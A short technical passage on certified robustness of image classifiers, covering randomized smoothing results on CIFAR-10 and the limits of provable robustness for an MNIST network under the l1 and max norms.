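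Smoothing can still work at small limits and on small images. Blum and colleagues guaranteed the correct answer for 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at a limit of 2/255, more than the other methods in their comparison. Their theorem covers methods that treat the classifier as a black box, so it does not rule out proofs that analyse a particular network's weights, such as the proof for the MNIST network at an ε of 0.4.

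Proofs of that kind do not automatically extend to other norms either. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) describes an MNIST network trained with a penalty aimed at the l1 norm and adversarial training aimed at the max norm. The proof limited the network's error rate to 15.7% under l1 attack but gave no useful limit under max-norm attack. The max-norm attacks tried caused errors on only 9.4% of images, so the network may well be robust in that norm too.
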